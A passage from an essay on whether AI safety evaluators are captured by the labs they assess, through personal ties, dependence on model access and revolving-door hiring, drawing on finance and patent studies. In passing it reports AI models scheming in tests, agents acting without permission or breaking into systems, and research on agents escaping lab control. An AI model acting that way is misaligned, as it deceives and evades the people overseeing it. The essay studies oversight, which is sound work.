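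This was good scientific practice, although Kaplan's doubt happened to favor the more reassuring result. The two also disagreed only about how models behave, and agreed that Anthropic should be building them. A lab can hire many people who are frightened of AI and still have few who think the lab should not train its next model. Recruiting for that kind of dissent would mean hiring some people who say this at the interview, and promoting them if they still say it two years later.

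## Whether friendships and shared networks soften scrutiny

A safety researcher may feel loyal to a company that has never employed her because her partner or closest friends work there. If Kwak is right about relationships, she will judge that company more gently than a stranger would. Few researchers have tested this on people who oversee an industry. One of the closest tests involves Dutch financial supervisors.

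### The Dutch supervisors

Veltrop and de Haan (2014), in *I Just Cannot Get You Out of My Head*, surveyed supervisors at two Dutch institutions. De Nederlandsche Bank, the central bank, monitors the health of banks, insurers and pension funds, and the Autoriteit Financiële Markten monitors how financial firms behave. About half of the country's financial supervisors had come from the industry.

The researchers measured how strongly supervisors identified with the financial sector by adapting a six-item scale of attachment to a group. Supervisors rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with statements such as "when someone criticizes the financial sector, it feels like a personal insult". For another item, they reported whether they usually said "we" or "they" when talking about the sector.

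Supervisors who had worked in finance for longer identified more with the sector, but the correlation was weak (0.17), so earlier jobs explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in identification. Those who identified more with the sector also reported doing their own jobs less well, though this association was modest too.

The survey also asked how strongly people identified with being a supervisor, using statements such as "Being a supervisor is an important part of who I am". Attachment to the financial sector was linked to worse performance only among those with a weak professional identity. Veltrop and de Haan therefore recommended training courses and professional groups for supervisors. Testing AI models is a much newer occupation, so its members probably have less of a professional identity to protect them.

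The study doesn't show that any supervisor was lenient with a bank. It measured performance with general statements such as "adequately completes assigned duties", which don't measure leniency. Because the survey was anonymous, the researchers couldn't ask managers for ratings, so they asked supervisors to guess how their boss would rate them. These guesses had a correlation of only 0.17 with the supervisors' formal evaluations. Someone who disliked working at the agency might both miss the financial sector and expect a poor rating, without either causing the other.

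The survey also covered only two institutions, one of which employed both researchers. It asked about the financial sector as a whole, not about friends at particular banks, so it supports Kwak's argument about identity better than his argument about relationships.

### Ties that people have made public

The best-documented personal ties in AI safety appear in Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017). Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. As part of the grant, Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director.

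Open Philanthropy disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, then researchers at OpenAI, lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Both were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, and Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

Open Philanthropy expected to achieve more through its partnership with OpenAI than through funding alone, and it believed that existing relationships would make conversations between the two more productive. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to encourage research on making AI systems behave as people intend.

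But the ties also affected the advice Open Philanthropy received. It considered OpenAI and DeepMind the two best candidates for such a partnership, largely on the advice of its technical advisers, two of whom worked at OpenAI. They may well have been right, since both labs became very important. Open Philanthropy also sensibly planned to review whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did. However, Karnofsky and his friends at OpenAI were among the people best able to judge this, and they had personal reasons to hope that it had.

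The Amodeis later left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, where Daniela is president. Karnofsky, by then her husband, joined the company in January 2025 (Mathews and Goldman, 2025). According to his profile at Harvard, Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*, he focuses on the design of Anthropic's RSP. He therefore helps write the rules meant to restrain a company his wife helps run. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Daniela held about 241 million shares before the listing, including his options and stock units. Like the other founders, she has pledged most of her equity to charity.

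Before he joined Anthropic, Karnofsky wrote that he had a significant conflict of interest that wasn't going away, and that he couldn't claim to be impartial even if his wife sold all her shares. He also said that the world would pause AI development if it were up to him, and that the policies he supported would mostly reduce the value of those shares, if they affected it at all.

Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a project, and went on to head safety at CAISI, the US government institute. Between them, the three housemates of 2017 have also run a large funder and a frontier lab. Their careers show how closely a lab can be connected to the people who fund, test and oversee work on its models, but they don't show that any of the three has been lenient towards the others.

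Similar ties exist within Anthropic's leadership. The Straits Times reports that a majority of the seven co-founders will direct 50.1 per cent of the votes on important company matters, and that some of them have known each other for more than a decade. Four of the other six would have to agree in order to outvote Dario Amodei, and one of those six is his sister. He still has less personal control than a chief executive who holds a majority of the votes himself.

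### Private warnings and public criticism

Close ties help people share information. A researcher at an evaluator can ask a former colleague at a lab whether a strange test result is real, and get a more candid answer than the lab's press office would give. A worried employee can describe a problem to a friend outside the company before deciding whether to make a formal complaint. Close ties also make vetting faster. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, said in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that he had to vet strangers who applied, whereas people he knew were much easier to assess.

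The same ties also give people more to lose by criticising publicly. In *Navigating an ecosystem that might or might not be bad for the world*, two people who work on LessWrong discuss whether to keep calling out bad behaviour in the AI safety community. One of them wonders what to tell promising young researchers who seem too trusting of the people around them. He finds confronting bad behaviour socially rewarding in some ways, but also feels that he is "continuously paying costs while alienating people". He needs to hire from the same community and wants friends in it.

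He also thinks that mild criticism from many people usually achieves nothing, because nobody combines it into a decision, so one person has to push hard. That person bears most of the burden, while everyone benefits if she is right. If so, many people may share a concern about a company and each wait for somebody else to raise it.

He most fears that social pressure will turn him against people who have done nothing wrong, and that he won't notice the pressure. He worries less about being misled about critics of the labs, because he trusts his own judgment there. He was thinking aloud with a friend, and one person's account can't show how common such pressure is. But the pressure he describes can make someone too harsh towards a group's rivals as well as too gentle towards its friends. Zarkesh later described similar pressure at Anthropic.

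Important warnings don't always spread through private channels either. The same speaker wished the community had noticed the problems earlier at FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder gave heavily to effective altruist causes before the exchange collapsed in 2022. He recalled that FTX had seemed to do some fishy things but nothing clearly bad. Friends can easily excuse that kind of evidence, and each person may have only a small piece of it.

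Criticising an AI company is likely to become riskier for safety researchers as more of their field works there. The LessWrong essay *Have we already lost* estimates that by 2026 Anthropic employed most of the field's talent, weighted by skill, and argues that the safety community has no real existence outside the company. One reader called this an exaggeration and pointed to the many other safety organizations. Another thought it plausible for technical research but false for governance and public opinion. If the second reader is right, a technical researcher who criticises Anthropic risks offending more of her peers than a policy researcher does.

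*EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a test of whether shared networks and donations affect scrutiny. It predicts that over five years, funding for groups that have called for binding limits on frontier AI will grow more slowly than funding for the field as a whole. The essay notes that money from governments and other foundations could prevent this. Slower growth would be only weak evidence of capture, because donors might sincerely think those groups do worse work.

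### The argument over insularity

An article in Transformer, an AI publication whose main funder is Open Philanthropy's successor, Coefficient Giving, argues that AI safety has become an intellectual bubble. Its funders and researchers often live and work close together, so a few ideas can dominate without enough testing. The article's main example is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how a model works by studying its internal parts. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and blamed the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers.

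The same article describes a paper arguing that the field has the opposite bias. The paper warns that a tight-knit group of researchers may read too much into signs that AI systems are scheming against people, because the group already expects such behaviour. If so, the agreement that a close network produces need not suit the labs, and can leave researchers more alarmed than the evidence warrants.

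Several commenters on Transformer's site thought the criticism was out of date. They noted that training programmes now recruit well beyond effective altruism, and that the UK AI Security Institute had tried to involve academics through a conference and a £15 million grant programme. One doubted that academia would do better in a fair comparison. Another argued that every fast-moving field is insular and that interfering would stop its progress. But someone who runs an AI safety programme agreed with the article that the field spends too little time checking its reasoning.

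The field has grown, which should weaken the influence of any one circle of friends, but growth improves scrutiny only if newcomers get to make grants, review research or test models. New students make little difference if the same few friends still decide which of their findings to take seriously.

### What has been tried

Disclosure is the simplest remedy, but it can intrude on people's private lives. According to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing staff members' relationships with grantees in August 2017, five months after the OpenAI grant page appeared. It also removed most of its earlier disclosures, partly to protect the privacy of staff and grantees. Staff still had to disclose these relationships to the people who approved grants.

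This protects privacy, but outsiders can no longer judge the ties for themselves. Disclosure also does not reliably reduce bias. In the coin-jar experiment, advisers exaggerated more after disclosing their incentives. Disclosing ties to a manager who can reassign the work should be safer than disclosing them to someone who has to rely on the advice anyway.

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires staff who investigate grants to disclose relevant relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and mentors internally, and to update the list at least once a year. The legal team can then inform the other approvers, require an independent reviewer, or remove the person from the investigation. The policy also discourages staff from taking seats on grantees' boards, such as the one Karnofsky held at OpenAI. It gives no figures on how often people step aside or whether this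 changes any decisions.

Recusal can also remove the person who knows most. *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Danielle Li, 2017) found that reviewers of grant applications at the US National Institutes of Health were more biased about projects in their own area, but also better informed about the quality of those projects. On balance, their knowledge improved decisions slightly more than their bias harmed them. The study covered intellectual ties, not marriages or shared houses, so it doesn't justify letting people assess their partners' work. But it suggests that a former colleague should be able to give evidence about a lab even if she has no vote on the final judgment.

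Outside reviewers have fewer loyalties but may not understand the work. Someone replying to the LessWrong post *Publish or perish* argued that important technical research is often hard to explain to non-experts, and doubted that submitting more papers to machine learning conferences would fix this. Conferences are also slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest take about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time in frontier AI. Outsiders may be most useful for narrower questions, such as whether an experiment had a proper control group, which a good statistician can answer without knowing anyone at the lab.

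Some institutions appoint a contrarian to criticise them. The US tax agency, for example, has a National Taxpayer Advocate who reports on its failings directly to Congress. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers found that people who really disagreed with a group did more to stimulate original thinking than people playing devil's advocate. A lab that wants a contrarian should therefore look for someone who already thinks a planned launch is a mistake, and have her report to the board instead of to the friends whose work she is criticising.

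## Whether dependence on access softens criticism

An evaluator with no friends at a lab may still need access to its next model. If a harsh report would make the lab less willing to grant it, she has a reason to write a milder one, even if nobody threatens her. She knows that the lab can choose other testers next time and could cite a tight schedule as the reason.

Suppose an evaluator values publishing one criticism of a company at 10. She also expects to write eight more reports on the company's models, worth 5 each, or 40 in all. If publishing has a probability *p* of ending her access, her expected loss is 40*p*, which exceeds the value of publishing whenever *p* is above 25 per cent. If she guesses that the risk is one in three, she will stay quiet, even if the company would have taken the criticism well.

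But she'll face the same choice with every later report. If she always holds back, readers will learn less from them. Suppose each report is then worth 2 instead of 5. Her access is now worth only 16, and silence is the better choice only if the risk of losing that access is above 62.5 per cent. This is easy to miss when deciding about one report at a time, because a single omission looks small beside years of access.

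### Reporters and stock analysts

Journalists who cover governments have long faced this problem, since officials supply much of their news. In 1990 the political scientist W. Lance Bennett argued that American reporters "index" the range of opinions in their stories to the range among officials. He studied the New York Times's coverage from 1983 to 1986 of US funding for the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. Critical views appeared in the paper while Congress resisted the president and faded when Congress gave in, although polls showed most of the public still opposed the funding. Reporters may have feared losing their sources, but they may also have thought the people with the power to decide were the most newsworthy.

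In May 2004 the New York Times's editors concluded that some of its reporting on Iraq's supposed weapons before the 2003 invasion was "not as rigorous as it should have been". Several stories had relied on Iraqi exiles who wanted the United States to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and American officials had eagerly confirmed their accounts. The paper tended to display alarming claims prominently and sometimes buried later articles that cast doubt on them. The editors partly blamed their own rush to print scoops. Daniel Okrent, the public editor, who handled readers' complaints, added that the paper had coddled its sources. Neither he nor the editors could say how much of the damage came from protecting sources and how much from the belief, shared by many governments, that Iraq had the weapons.

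Researchers have measured the exchange better among stock analysts, who forecast companies' profits and advise investors whether to buy the shares. Shuping Chen and Dawn Matsumoto (2006) reasoned that if managers reward favourable analysts with information, those analysts' forecasts should become more accurate relative to their competitors'. They compared accuracy before and after analysts issued recommendations, and found that the more favourable analysts improved more.

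The advantage largely disappeared after October 2000, when an American rule called Regulation Fair Disclosure took effect. Under the rule, a company that deliberately gives important information to selected analysts must give it to the public at the same time. The timing suggests that managers had been favouring friendly analysts, though the stock market crash and other reforms also changed analysts' work in those years.

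William Mayew (2008) found that managers still favoured some analysts in public. Companies hold conference calls about their results, and managers can choose which analysts get to ask a question. In transcripts of these calls, analysts with favourable recommendations were more likely to ask one, though the link was weaker for the most prestigious analysts. Some pessimistic analysts may not have tried to ask a question, so favouritism may not explain the whole pattern.

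The 2000 rule did not end private contact either. In a 2015 paper by Lawrence Brown and colleagues, 365 surveyed analysts rated private conversations with managers as more useful for their forecasts than their own primary research. Together, these studies give stronger evidence that companies reward favourable analysts than that analysts become favourable to earn the reward. If AI evaluators resemble analysts, the least famous evaluators should have the most to fear from publishing bad news.

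### The terms on which evaluators see models

METR is a useful case because it depends on the labs for access but not for funding. METR says that it relies on donations, has never accepted money from AI companies, and cannot take gifts from employees of frontier labs. METR's *Updates* records that it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But the companies give METR a lot of free use of their models. A lab in a dispute with METR couldn't bankrupt it, but could withdraw access to much of what it studies.

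METR began with informal trials. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a post on the Alignment Forum, quotes a statement on METR's website that companies had provided non-public access and compute credits, but that formal arrangements and commitments on access were still needed. In 2025 OpenAI gave METR about three weeks with its o3 model before release, and about four weeks with GPT-5.

For GPT-5, OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's public report. Lucas Sato of METR later said the report had left out details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone, and he thought such a review was reasonable for a report that nobody intended as formal oversight.

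The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some staff and outside groups only days to test new models, compared with months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and that it balanced speed with thoroughness.

METR got better terms for a pilot study of whether AI agents inside a lab could escape its control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR wrote each company a private report, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, which reposts METR's announcement. The company could decide which of its non-public evidence METR might disclose, but had no editorial control over the public report. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, it had left out nothing else important to its conclusions.

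The UK AI Security Institute, which also helps to fund METR, has public money but still relies on voluntary agreements. When the government set it up in 2023, it said that the institute was not a regulator and would not declare any system safe. A company that disliked the institute's findings could decline to send the next model. (Some of the institute's staff later take jobs at the labs, which gives them a further reason for tact.)

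Apollo Research, a British evaluator that tests AI systems for signs of deception, has often published its results through AI developers' safety reports. In 2025 it tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and found so much scheming that it advised against releasing that version, either publicly or inside the company. To its credit, Anthropic published the advice in its report on the finished model, and said it had largely fixed the underlying problem. But readers who learn of an evaluator's warning from the company depend on the company's willingness to publish it.

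People can also change their work in anticipation of a review. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. The article includes no reply from OpenAI. An evaluator who expects similar treatment might avoid running a test that would cause trouble, and a record of redactions would not reveal that omission.

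### Unwelcome findings

METR has nevertheless published several criticisms of Anthropic, whose models it needs. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) replied in May that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its own staff and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the argument overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before it could fully automate it.

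METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and other evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It published one review of the report as first received and another that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make. This let readers see what the company had got wrong before correcting it.

The next reviewers had a stronger temptation to be polite. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of their work. Anthropic did neither. They made some small changes in response to its comments on their draft but did not change any conclusions. According to thezvi's summary, METR questioned the report's methods but affirmed that the risk was low.

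An honest evaluator would criticise the method but accept the conclusion if the conclusion were right and the argument for it poor. An evaluator softened by dependence on access might do the same, since a company can tolerate complaints about a survey much more easily than a statement that its model is dangerous. The two are hard to tell apart while the risk really is low.

METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack is limited evidence of its independence. METR took no payment for it and published a detailed account of how OpenAI's agents had behaved. But OpenAI had already disclosed the attack, so an outside inquiry could help the company as well as harm it. Revealing an incident that OpenAI had not announced would have taken more courage.

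The UK institute also reported that an agent had acted without permission while the institute was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5, a finding the company might have preferred to keep quiet. Anthropic referred readers to the report and promised to assess the transcripts itself. These cases show that dependence on access doesn't always stop evaluators from publishing such findings, but not how often it does, because there is no public list of the findings they decided not to publish.

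### Evaluators inside the building

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. The following month Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal tools, on broadly the same terms as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The METR employees are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or some details of how the models are built.

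Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three levels of evaluator. Those at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level see more and may publish without approval. METR is the only evaluator at the highest level. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require it to remove information in categories agreed beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thought the removals were justified.

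The evaluators with the least access are thus the most constrained, much as the less prestigious analysts in Mayew's study had the most to lose. Anthropic would attract a lot of attention if it cut off METR, but few people would notice if it stopped calling a small specialist group.

Inside access does turn up information. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three cases in which its models broke into real systems during tests. While gathering material for METR, it found some transcripts the search had missed, and these led to a fourth case, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. METR had not yet read the missing transcripts, so preparing to share material with it was enough to uncover the fourth case.

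In its longest inquiry at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, as thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and eleven weeks of close contact with the company made them more worried.

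METR's alarming finding counts against the idea that access always softens criticism, but Anthropic may have welcomed it. The company was about to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that its AI makes its researchers faster. The finding also supported Amodei's argument that the whole industry should slow down.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

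Outsiders can't easily check any of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could help other developers go faster, which is a reasonable concern if the aim is to slow the race. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk and listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgment far more than was ideal.

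Anthropic removed nothing from the October review, although it could have vetoed the whole thing. The difference from November is probably due to METR's access. The October reviewers worked only from the internal risk report, while the November reviewers had seen a great deal of confidential data. An evaluator with deeper access can form a better-founded opinion, but readers have fewer ways to check it.

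Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and companies can't get away with hiring overly friendly evaluators. She thought the Hugging Face report came fairly close to that standard, although METR had withheld its prompts and code.

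Embedded evaluators are also exposed to the social pressures that Kwak described. Anthropic's staff may talk to the METR team as colleagues working on the same risks. The team will see daily how hard the safety staff work, and may start to feel that a blunt report would let those staff down. Bank supervisors have faced similar pressures. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, interviewed New York Fed staff about the bank's failures before the financial crisis, and one told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in."

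Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison weakens the company's case. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he says that large banks get whole teams of examiners whose members rotate, and that six people will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Rotation would also limit how attached evaluators become to a lab, though each newcomer would have to learn the lab's systems from scratch.

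Anthropic acknowledges that there are no agreed standards yet for evaluators' funding, access or reporting. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they examine or depend on it financially. Yet Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture directly for its work as an embedded evaluator, and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. Accenture's position looks much closer than METR's to that of the auditors in Bazerman's experiments.

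### Access as a legal right

A law could take away the company's power to end the arrangement. The European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model, or appoint independent experts to do it, when the company's answers are insufficient or the Commission suspects serious risks. The Commission can demand access to the model and its source code. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to use these powers only since August 2026, so there is little experience of how they work.

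In the earlier calculation, a firm legal right to access brings *p* close to zero, so a critic no longer gains by holding back. An official would still want cooperation, because a company can obey an order slowly and bury the useful document among thousands of others. The New York Fed had a legal right to examine Goldman Sachs, yet Carmen Segarra's own supervisor pressured her to soften her finding.

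The rule that helped with stock analysts made companies share information more widely, so analysts gained less from being friendly. A similar rule for AI could require a lab that shows one evaluator evidence about risk to show it to any other qualified evaluator who agrees to keep it confidential. This would increase the risk of leaks, and someone would have to decide who was qualified. But a second team could then check METR's conclusions against the evidence that Anthropic removed, and a lab would gain less by favouring the gentler evaluator.

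## What the revolving door does to regulators and evaluators

A legal right to see a model would free its testers from the fear of losing access, but some of them would still hope to work for the company that built it. Economists have two opposed theories of how such hopes affect officials. In the first, usually called "quid pro quo", companies hire people who have done them favours, so an ambitious official will go easy on them. In the second, usually called "human capital", companies hire people who have shown skill, so she will enforce the rules harder because every tough case shows her ability.

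### Favours to a future employer

The clearest evidence of favours comes from the US patent office, whose examiners often leave to work for the law firms that file patent applications. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, matched about a million applications to the examiners who decided them and the firms that filed them. They describe each decision with an equation:

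*y* = *θx* + *η* + *ε*

Here *y* is how much protection the examiner grants, *x* is how much she wants to work for the firm, and *η* and *ε* together make up the protection she thinks the firm should get. Capture means *θ* is greater than zero. Capture is hard to detect because *η* may rise with *x*. An examiner who admires a firm's work might approve more of it and also want to join the firm, without doing it any favours.

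The patent office is a good place to test whether examiners do favours for firms or simply admire them, because it assigns applications within each technical speciality more or less at random. Examiners approved 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points more of the applications from firms that later hired them. The average approval rate was 63 per cent. The gap remained when Tabakovic and Wollmann controlled for how generous each examiner was in general and how successful each firm was.

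Examiners were also more lenient with firms that might have hired them but didn't. Their approval rate was about 5 percentage points higher for other firms in the same postal district as their future employer. Examiners who later left the patent office were more lenient with firms near their old university, where they were more likely to look for work, while those who stayed showed no such preference. The leniency was greatest in years when firms were hiring. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers also received 21 to 27 per cent fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that the inventions were weaker.

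Admiration for a particular firm can't easily explain all of this. But Tabakovic and Wollmann point out that a tacit understanding, or just a habit of being agreeable to possible employers, would produce the same pattern without a deal.

Credit-rating analysts, who grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, often move to the companies and banks whose debt they grade. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared analysts' ratings with those from other agencies and found that analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers before switching jobs, but not those of the other firms they rated. The effect was modest, roughly a tenth of a standard deviation according to Tabakovic and Wollmann.

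Kempf (2019) took a much more favourable view of the same profession in *The Job Rating Game*. She followed 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's and 24,406 of their ratings of securitized debt from 2000 to 2009. A separate team at Moody's later revised ratings that no longer looked right, so she could measure an analyst's accuracy by the size of those revisions. Analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate than their peers were 5.5 percentage points more likely to get a job at a prestigious investment bank, an increase of 78 per cent.

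Banks may have hired the cleverest analysts, so Kempf tested whether the prospect of a job also made people work harder. She looked at how accurate the same analyst's ratings were when banks were hiring more, or when colleagues who had started in the same year left for banks. She estimated that a one standard deviation rise in the chance of being hired made ratings 38 to 44 per cent more accurate.

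Kempf also found evidence of favouritism. Optimism about a particular bank's deals made an analyst more likely to get a job there, although optimism in general didn't help her get hired. In an earlier draft, Kempf (2016) reported that future employers' deals made up less than 10 per cent of those that departing analysts rated, so the bias hardly affected their overall record. Her results are therefore compatible with those of Cornaggia and colleagues, because an analyst can be unusually careful with most of her work and still be too generous to the bank she is about to join.

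### Toughness as an advertisement

Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, often leave for law firms that defend companies against it. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) traced 336 SEC trial lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. About 31 per cent of the lawyers left for private law firms. The researchers measured how tough enforcement was by the damages the SEC collected, whether prosecutors also brought criminal proceedings, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally.

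The SEC lawyers who enforced most toughly were those who later joined firms that specialise in fighting the SEC. When a lawyer's future employer was more specialised than three-quarters of the others, damages were 28 per cent higher than when the employer was typical, and criminal proceedings and charges against the chief executive were each about 7 per cent more likely. However, some results suggested favours. Enforcement was weaker on some measures when the lawyers were based in Washington, near the SEC's leadership, or later joined firms full of former SEC staff.

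The study covers only cases the SEC chose to bring. A lawyer who wanted to please a future employer could more safely drop an investigation, which leaves no public record. The researchers checked cases with heavy press coverage, where lawyers would have found it harder to drop the charges, and found no sign of this. Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told The New York Times that he did not dispute the findings but doubted that one study could track every way the revolving door might affect the SEC.

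A later study of the same agency suggests the opposite. US law bars senior federal officials from contacting their old agency for a year after they leave, but only if their base pay was above a threshold ($172,400 in 2021). *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) found that salaries at 33 federal agencies clustered just below the threshold. It estimates that about half of the staff just below it gave up pay, $6,400 on average, to avoid the restriction. The SEC was exempt until 2013, and its salaries showed no such clustering before then. When the ban began to apply, SEC lawyers above the threshold started enforcing more, even though their outside job prospects had just worsened.

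Kalmenovitz and colleagues studied how officials responded to a change in the law while still in office, which avoids judging them by where they later worked. But they measured how much enforcement the lawyers did, while deHaan and colleagues measured how well the SEC did once it had filed a case. A lawyer who hopes to join a law firm might start fewer cases but litigate them harder. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, called the research on SEC staff inconclusive, and it still is. According to the University of Hong Kong, another study Kalmenovitz co-wrote, with Duchin and Wang, found that regulators who moved between government and business enforced the rules more strictly than those who didn't.

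Bank regulators also seem to leave more often when enforcement is tough. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected the online CVs of 34,064 people who had worked for American bank regulators. More of them left for the private sector in the states and years with the most severe enforcement actions, which is the opposite of what one would expect if banks were paying for leniency. Lucca, who worked at the New York Fed, and his co-authors suggest that banks were paying for people who understood the rules, which might tempt regulators to make the rules needlessly complicated. They admit that the test is crude. Banks in trouble probably attract more enforcement and need more help with compliance, so the trouble could explain the hiring, and individual favours might not show up in the totals.

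Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, found that when financial firms hired former regulators as executives between 2001 and 2015, firm-specific share-price volatility fell in the next quarter by about 7.5 per cent of its average. The firms also borrowed less. Hiring someone from an agency that didn't regulate the firm had no such effect. They found little sign of lighter enforcement in the two years before or after the hire, though they could see only public actions. The regulator may have told some of these firms to reduce their risks, in which case the hire was part of the firm's response and didn't cause the reduction.

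### Why the answers differ

Suppose an official hopes for a job at any of four companies. A soft decision in favour of one would raise her chance of an offer from that company by 6 percentage points. If the other three can see that her work was poor, and each becomes 3 points less likely to hire her, she loses a total of 9 points to gain 6. If they can't see it, she gains the 6 points and loses nothing.

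A patent examiner is close to the second case. Her supervisor has to approve her decisions, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe this approval as mostly a rubber stamp. The cover sheet of each decision names the examiner and the law firm and gives little other information, so the firm knows which examiner to credit. Citations show that a patent is weak only years later, when she may already have left the patent office.

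An SEC trial lawyer works in front of a judge and opposing lawyers, some of whom may be her future colleagues, so every firm in the field can see whether she is good. Moody's analysts are an intermediate case. They had enough discretion to favour a particular bank, but another team later checked their ratings. This fits Kempf's finding that analysts who left for a bank were accurate in general but less accurate about the bank they were about to join.

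The prospect of a better-paid job gives an official more reason to do excellent work if everyone can check it, but more reason to do favours if nobody can.

### Inside the New York Fed

David Beim's 2009 report for the New York Fed came closer than any of these studies to showing what officials say to each other. Staff told him that they were afraid to contradict their bosses and that the pursuit of consensus watered down their findings. He recommended hiring examiners who would speak up and encouraging them to disagree.

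Carmen Segarra, one of the specialists the New York Fed hired after the financial crisis, joined in October 2011 and lasted seven months. In September 2014, the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published extracts from about 46 hours of her secret recordings. Several concern a deal in which Goldman Sachs temporarily took shares from the Spanish bank Santander, which helped Santander meet a capital requirement. A senior Fed supervisor called the deal "legal but shady". His team questioned Goldman about it but did not try to stop it. Afterwards, a team member suggested reassuring Goldman that the questions weren't a criticism, so that it would keep disclosing such deals.

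The New York Fed categorically rejected the allegations about the integrity of its supervision and said it had dismissed Segarra entirely because of her performance. A court threw out her lawsuit in 2014 because the whistleblower law she relied on didn't cover her complaint, and an appeals court agreed the next year. Neither court decided whether she had been right about Goldman. William Dudley, the New York Fed's president, told senators that a bank supervisor was more like a fire warden than a police officer on the beat.

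The recordings cover a small part of the Fed's work, and Segarra chose what to record. But fear of superiors and wanting the bank to cooperate are enough to explain a soft approach in the Santander discussion, even if nobody there wanted a job at Goldman. A ban on moving to Goldman would not have changed either motive.

### Moves between AI institutes and labs

Government AI institutes hired from the labs from the beginning. In October 2023 the British government announced that Jade Leung, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, had joined the taskforce that became the UK AI Security Institute. She later became the institute's chief technology officer. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had led safety research at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Paul Christiano, who had also worked at OpenAI, joined the US institute in April 2024.

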